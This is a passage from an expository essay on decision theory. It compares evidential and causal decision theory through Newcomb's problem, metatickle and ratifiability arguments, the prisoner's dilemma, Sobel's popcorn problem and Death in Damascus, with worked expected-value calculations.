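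Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop thinking merely because two acts have the same score. As long as the choice is still evidence about the million, further thought might uncover something relevant. Even if the agent did stop at a tie, any slight further loss of evidence would put two-boxing ahead, and deliberation would start again.

The agent's final opinion about the million depends on the model's assumptions. In Huttegger's simplest version, the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, so they meet at one half, and the agent ends up thinking the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. He treats this result as an artifact. When he lets the probabilities vary separately, he can add the plausible assumption that agents who become certain of two-boxing also become certain that the predictor foresaw it. These agents take both boxes and expect to find only $1,000. In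 both versions, deliberation always ends in two-boxing if the agent starts with some uncertainty about all three probabilities.

This answers Skyrms, who granted that self-knowledge removes the evidence but argued that EDT could still fail to recommend two-boxing. Huttegger shows that the failure came from making the gap depend only on how certain the agent is of the act. But his result follows from assuming that the agent expects the two conditional probabilities to be equal by the end of deliberation. His model therefore does not show that deliberation removes the evidence.

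Huttegger accepts that the assumption can fail. Deliberation may cycle without producing new information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how they decide than they know themselves. He notes that the evidence need not disappear entirely, since the agent will turn toward two-boxing once it is weak enough. With the standard payoffs, though, it has to be very weak. Suppose that, among people with exactly the agent's final beliefs and desires, the predictor is right 50.1 percent of the time whichever act they choose. Under EDT, one-boxing then has an expected value of 501,000 and two-boxing 500,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

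Huttegger requires that the agent act with integrity. This excludes anyone who thinks the predictor has found some influence on their choice besides their own reasons. Huttegger describes such a person as "of two minds", with one part that deliberates and a hidden part that helps settle what they do.

Huttegger compares this with a stronger claim by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event. If Ramsey was right, the choice of boxes never gives the chooser evidence about a forecast made yesterday, and EDT recommends two-boxing without needing any account of deliberation. Huttegger claims this independence only for agents with integrity.

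Huttegger also thinks that losing integrity is a problem for followers of CDT. They still take both boxes, but they too must admit that something besides their reasons influences what they do, and he suggests that they may choose "correctly for the wrong reasons". That seems unfair to CDT, whose reason for two-boxing is that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. This is true however well the chooser understands themselves.

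### Whether an evidentialist should want to take both boxes

Seidenfeld raised the case of an infallible predictor, where the metatickle seems to make no difference. If the agent is certain that the predictor never errs, the probability of taking both boxes and finding the million is zero. Learning more about oneself cannot change this, because ordinary conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. Provided the agent still gives both acts some probability, the million remains certain given one-boxing and impossible given two-boxing, so the difference between the two conditional probabilities stays at 1. It can shrink only if the agent comes to doubt that the predictor is infallible. Eells can reply that such certainty is unrealistic, but his defense was supposed to cover any beliefs a rational agent might have.

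Some evidentialists see no reason to extend the tickle defense to Newcomb's problem. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed uses the defense in medical cases, where it is plausible that a lesion leads people to smoke by changing what they want, and agrees that EDT recommends smoking there. In Newcomb's problem, he favors taking one box. He relies on the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which he says "seems to me to be a strong argument for one-boxing" (quoted in Wells, *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*). According to this argument, one-boxing is rational because people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

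Wells rejects the argument with a case in which the predictor looks for something else. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else, and suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box. The one-boxers are again much richer, but only because the observer favored them, and each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same kind of reason, since the predictor rewards some feature of their brains before they choose.

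Wells notes that EDT itself recommends two-boxing in the blue-eyes case, because people know their own eye color, and this knowledge screens off the choice from the million. Eells in effect claims that rational people can know whatever the predictor looks for just as they know their eye color. If they cannot, it is understandable that Ahmed treats the two kinds of case differently. A gene may influence only what people want, but a good predictor can take account of everything that leads to the choice, including people's attempts to work out what the predictor has done.

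EDT also might not recommend acquiring the self-knowledge. Wells considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which people may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Followers of EDT know that they would take both boxes after looking, whatever they saw, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, they would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

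The same calculation seems to apply to reflecting on one's own mind. An agent who has not yet reflected, and who expects that reflecting would lead to two-boxing, can expect $101,000 from reflecting and $900,000 from taking one box at once. Huttegger follows the philosopher James Joyce in holding that a fully rational choice uses all the available information, and the metatickle is part of that information. But an agent who used EDT to decide whether to reflect would pay a large sum to avoid learning about the metatickle.

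## The prisoner's dilemma, the popcorn problem and Death in Damascus: ratifiability and the limits of independence

Before they finish deliberating, agents can suppose that they have reached a particular decision and check whether the chosen act would still seem best to them. Jeffrey called an act that passes this test ratifiable. He built the test into the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), with the slogan "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

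### Supposing a decision

The test separates a decision from the act that carries it out, since a person can decide to confess and then have a stroke before speaking. Let A be an act and A* the proposition that the agent finally decides to do A. In the formal version that Sobel gives, the score of any act B on the supposition of A* is

Des(B | A*) = Σ P(S | B & A*) × D(B & S)

Let A* be the decision to do A. When A* has nonzero probability, A is ratifiable if Des(A | A*) is at least as great as Des(B | A*) for every alternative B. The agent holds the decision fixed and compares all the acts, including those that would go against it. This comparison requires some chance that the agent will decide on one act and do another. If the agent were sure to carry out every decision, B & A* would have probability zero and Des(B | A*) would be undefined, which is the problem Eells had with rejected acts.

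Eells keeps the rule of maximizing expected value and applies it to the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Jeffrey lets the agent merely suppose a decision, and he changes the rule so that one should perform a ratifiable act even if another act currently has a higher expected value. Sobel therefore calls ratifiability a "tickle revision" of EDT rather than a defense of it. Agents who are unsure of their own desires can still use the ratifiability test, and Eells suggested that this may have been part of why it appealed to Jeffrey. The test also avoids causal notions, at least on the surface, though it requires treating decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them.

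Jeffrey's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess, and the payoffs are their years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is the dominant act. But a prisoner who expects the other to reason the same way will treat their own choice as strong evidence of the other's. If that evidence is nearly conclusive, the expected utility of confessing under EDT is about −4 and that of silence is about −1, so EDT recommends silence. The other prisoner has the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

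Jeffrey also assumes that, once a prisoner's decision is fixed, what the prisoner then does gives no further evidence about what the other does. If a prisoner has decided to confess, the other has almost certainly confessed too, so confessing would score −4 and staying silent −10. If the prisoner has decided to stay silent, the other is almost certainly silent, so confessing would score 0 and staying silent −1. Confessing scores higher in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable act.

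### Slips that both prisoners share

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the test fails. In it, anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after deciding to would probably stop the other too, and anything that made one confess after deciding to stay silent would probably do the same to the other. A prisoner who decides to confess but then doesn't has evidence that the other hasn't confessed either.

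| Supposed decision | Unrelated slips: confess / silent | Shared slips: confess / silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 / −10 | −4 / −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 / −1 | −4 / −1 |

With shared slips, silence is the only ratifiable act, although confessing is still dominant. The slips don't have to match perfectly. Let r be the probability that the other prisoner slips too, given that this one decided to confess but slipped. Silence then scores −10(1 − r) − r, which is better than the −4 for confessing when r is above two-thirds.

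Sobel doubts that anyone would reasonably expect slips to match. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the test assumes a final decision. Slips would have to come from things like death, a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, and there is little reason to expect these to affect both prisoners or neither. This argument may be weaker when the prisoners are clones, who might share a tendency to freeze under questioning. As Sobel points out, though, the variant only has to be possible for ratifiability to fail as a general rule.

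Jeffrey accepted the point. He was still sure that the prisoner should confess, but he wrote in the new edition that his rule gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases, though "alas!" not all. Sobel suspects that he inserted those words just before the book went to press.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains what went wrong. If the agent's probability for the chosen act is still short of 1 at the end of deliberation, a misleading correlation between acts and states can survive in the remainder. His own definition drops the separate decision and uses CDT to compare the acts. For any acts A and B, let

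U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(B & S)

Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every B. Supposing that one does A fixes the probabilities of the states, and every act is evaluated with those probabilities. Shared slips therefore no longer matter, so confessing is the only ratifiable act in van Fraassen's variant as well.

But this repair gives up most of what made ratifiability attractive to an evidentialist. Applying Skyrms's definition requires causal judgment about which states lie outside the agent's influence, and as Skyrms observes, anyone who can make that judgment could simply use CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce went further and argued that the motivation for ratifiability is itself causal, so even a version that gave all the right answers would not be purely evidential.

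Jeffrey later tried something else. In *Decision* he questions whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed while the agent's probability for an act moves toward 0 or 1. Jeffrey thinks that a Newcomb story supplies too many figures for this, because it makes the states strong evidence of the acts as well as the reverse. For an act A and a state B,

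P(A) / P(not-A) = [P(A | B) × P(B | not-A)] / [P(not-A | B) × P(B | A)]

Suppose the million has probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and one-boxing has probability 0.9 given the million. One-boxing must then have probability 0.5, and deliberation cannot change that without changing one of the other three figures. A critic can reply that Newcomb's story allows the third figure to change. An agent who becomes 99 percent sure of two-boxing can still think that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each act, as long as the probability of one-boxing given the million falls to about 0.08.

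### The popcorn problem

The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem both have a dominant act, and EDT must recommend that act once an agent regards the acts and states as independent. Sobel thinks this misled the defenders of the metatickle, and he devised the popcorn problem to show what happens when no act is dominant.

A filmgoer badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The filmgoer also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, when and only when there is some to buy. The filmgoer is highly suggestible and expects to go for popcorn if and only if this signal has its effect. Sobel ranks the outcomes without numbers, but illustrative values make the problem easier to follow.

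| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the probability of popcorn is 0.05 overall and 0.95 given that the filmgoer goes. If the probability of going is 0.04, the probability of popcorn given staying is 0.0125. EDT values going at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and staying at about −0.03. CDT uses 0.05 for both acts, so it values going at −9 and staying at −0.1. Sobel considers it plain that the filmgoer should stay, since there is almost certainly no popcorn.

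If the filmgoer deliberates as Eells described in 1984, they recalculate the scores as their leaning changes. Going scores higher at the start, so they lean toward going. Because going is a sign of popcorn, the probability of popcorn also rises, reaching about 0.94 by the time they are 99 percent sure of going. Sobel grants that deliberation may eventually make the acts independent of the popcorn, but by then the probability of popcorn is very high given either act. If it settles at 0.95, going scores 9 and staying scores −1.9.

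Independence therefore isn't enough. With these values, going is the better act whenever the probability of popcorn is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If the two conditional probabilities had both been 0.05, EDT would have recommended staying. In Newcomb's problem their shared value makes no difference, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any probability of the million.

Jeffrey's test does no better here, and Sobel argues that it fails under more natural assumptions than van Fraassen's. If the filmgoer has finally decided to go, there is almost certainly popcorn, and anything that stops the filmgoer on the way, such as a stroke, has nothing to do with what is on sale. Going then scores about 9 and staying about −2, so going is ratifiable. If the filmgoer has finally decided to stay but goes anyway, the most likely explanation is that the signal has overridden the decision, which means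 that there is popcorn. Going again scores about 9, against roughly 0 for staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is therefore the only ratifiable option, even though the filmgoer is nearly certain that the trip will be wasted.

Skyrms's definition would avoid this verdict, but only by allowing both acts, since each looks best to someone who is sure of doing it. If the agent is sure of staying, popcorn has a probability of 0.0125, so going scores −9.75 and staying scores about −0.03. If the agent is sure of going, going scores 9 and staying scores −1.9.

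### Initial and final credences

CDT would also recommend going if it used the filmgoer's final credences, since popcorn has become very probable. Sobel's objection compares what EDT recommends after deliberation with what CDT recommends before it. Jeffrey held that people act on the credences they have at the end of deliberation, and Huttegger requires a rational choice to use all the information available. If deliberation has really given the filmgoer evidence of popcorn, both theories should use it, and going is no longer foolish.

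Deliberation has probably not given the filmgoer any such evidence. The filmgoer leans toward going because of a calculation that would have come out the same whether or not the screen had flashed. A filmgoer who knows this has no reason to treat the leaning as evidence of the signal. The probability of popcorn should remain at 0.05, and EDT would then recommend staying. But a filmgoer who knows that EDT recommends staying will again think that only the signal could make them go. Going then becomes evidence of popcorn again, and the reasoning starts over.

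The problem seems to be the filmgoer's beliefs. It is hard to be almost sure both that one will go only under the influence of the signal and that one will do whatever EDT recommends, when EDT recommends going with or without the signal. Eells could use this point to defend his argument in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989) that Sobel's case is not a counterexample to EDT or to his account of deliberation.

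Sobel mentions another version that is harder to dismiss in this way. In it, the manager very reliably predicts how many people will come for popcorn and orders accordingly. Such a manager would also foresee the effect of the filmgoer's calculations, so leaning toward going really is evidence of popcorn. This version closely resembles Skyrms's Nice Demon case. An infallible demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act alone, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent starts out 90 percent sure of choosing the first. CDT scores the first act at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second at 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while EDT scores them at 1 and 2.

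Skyrms uses the Nice Demon to prove a general limit on the metatickle defense. Suppose that in a model of deliberation the conditional probabilities change continuously and the agent never becomes open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Skyrms shows that no such model makes EDT and CDT agree at the end of deliberation for every coherent starting point. The agent can't come to doubt the demon, since that would mean raising a probability from zero, so under EDT the first act scores 1 and the second scores 2 throughout. If the agent still settles on the first act, the final scores under CDT are 1 for the first act and 0 for the second. Skyrms allows that Eells and Jeffrey could answer by excluding agents with such beliefs.

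The disagreement doesn't clearly count against EDT. Paul Weirich, in *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986), takes the act with the larger reward to be the rational choice, as EDT does. Once a follower of EDT becomes certain of choosing that act, CDT recommends it too. So when no act is dominant, the two theories can recommend the same act at the end of deliberation even though CDT recommended a different one at the start. Whether this vindicates EDT depends on whether the agent's growing confidence reflects how the world is, as it does in the demon case and probably doesn't in the screen case.

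Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, objects to Eells's original argument and rejects a second argument for the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had concluded by 1994 that even where EDT gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reasons.

### Death in Damascus

In the popcorn problem, each act is evidence that it was the right one. Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, has the opposite structure. In the version Khan analyzes, Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written the place of their appointment in his book, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 either way.

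| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99 percent of the time, staying scores 0.1 under EDT and fleeing scores −0.9. Tereza will probably die either way, so she may as well avoid the journey. CDT gives no steady answer. Fleeing is better if the probability that Death is in Aleppo is below 0.45, and staying is better if it is above. As Tereza leans toward staying, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Damascus and prefers to flee, and the reverse happens as she leans toward fleeing, so neither act is ratifiable. Weirich thinks an act can still be rational in such a case, because the alternative that looks better on the supposition of that act is unratifiable too.

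Other causal theorists, including Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, let deliberation settle on a probability of fleeing, which Tereza could implement with a chance device. This probability must give the two acts equal expected utility. If x is the probability of fleeing, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), which equals 0.45 when x is 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474, which would be correct if dying were worth −10 instead of 0. The error doesn't affect her argument, which works the same way for any intermediate value.

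Khan asks whether Huttegger's model, in which self-knowledge gradually removes the evidence that acts provide, would bring a follower of EDT to the same mixed act. Let u be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and v the probability given that she flees. EDT scores staying at 10u and fleeing at 9 − 10v, so the acts tie when

u + v = 0.9

The model has three dimensions (u, v and the probability of fleeing), so Khan calls the set of points that satisfy this equation the plane of indifference. Staying scores higher when the sum is above 0.9, and fleeing scores higher when it is below.

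Self-knowledge makes u and v equal but doesn't determine their sum. In Newcomb's problem, whether one-boxing and two-boxing tie depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, so any process that reduces this difference to zero must end where two-boxing is better. For Tereza, the result depends on the value at which u and v become equal.

| How u = 0.01 and v = 0.99 become equal | Final value of both | EDT: stay / flee |
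|---|---|---|
| Both move equally | 0.5 | 5 / 4 |
| Only u moves | 0.99 | 9.9 / −0.9 |
| Only v moves | 0.01 | 0.1 / 8.9 |

Khan finds it most plausible that u and v move by equal amounts, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Khan calls this the shortest path to independence. The sum of u and v then stays the same, and so does EDT's ranking of the acts. Tereza therefore stays, as she was going to do before she reflected. If the metatickle worked in another way, she might flee.

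Khan shows that the same contrast holds for a whole class of payoffs. If surviving is worth a, dying is worth b and fleeing lowers the payoff by c, the two acts tie when u + v = (a − b − c)/(a − b), so a larger c shrinks the region in which Tereza flees. The route to independence can affect the recommendation only if the plane of indifference crosses the set of points where acts and states are independent. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't, so every route leads to the same recommendation.

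Khan suggests that this test could extend to problems with other payoffs, and it fits the popcorn problem well. In that problem, the plane crosses at a probability of 5/11. If the filmgoer's conditional probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.95 moved toward each other by equal amounts, they would meet at about 0.48, just high enough for EDT to recommend going. The probability of popcorn would have risen from 0.05 to 0.48 even though the filmgoer had learned nothing about the vendor.

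To end deliberation at the mixed act, Tereza would have to start with exactly that probability of fleeing and with u and v already adding up to 0.9, in which case deliberation would do nothing to bring her to that act. Otherwise u and v must leave the shortest path, and her probability of fleeing must reach the required value exactly when both reach 0.45. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced, and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile EDT and CDT.

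The mixed act may be the wrong target. Joyce's deliberator keeps treating each leaning as evidence of where Death will be, which makes every pure choice unstable. Huttegger's deliberator ends with self-knowledge that removes this evidence. If a follower of CDT had the same self-knowledge and also gave Death an even chance of being in either city, CDT would score staying at 5 and fleeing at 4, as EDT does, so both theories would recommend that Tereza stay. But neither theory explains why self-knowledge should leave her thinking that the chance is even.
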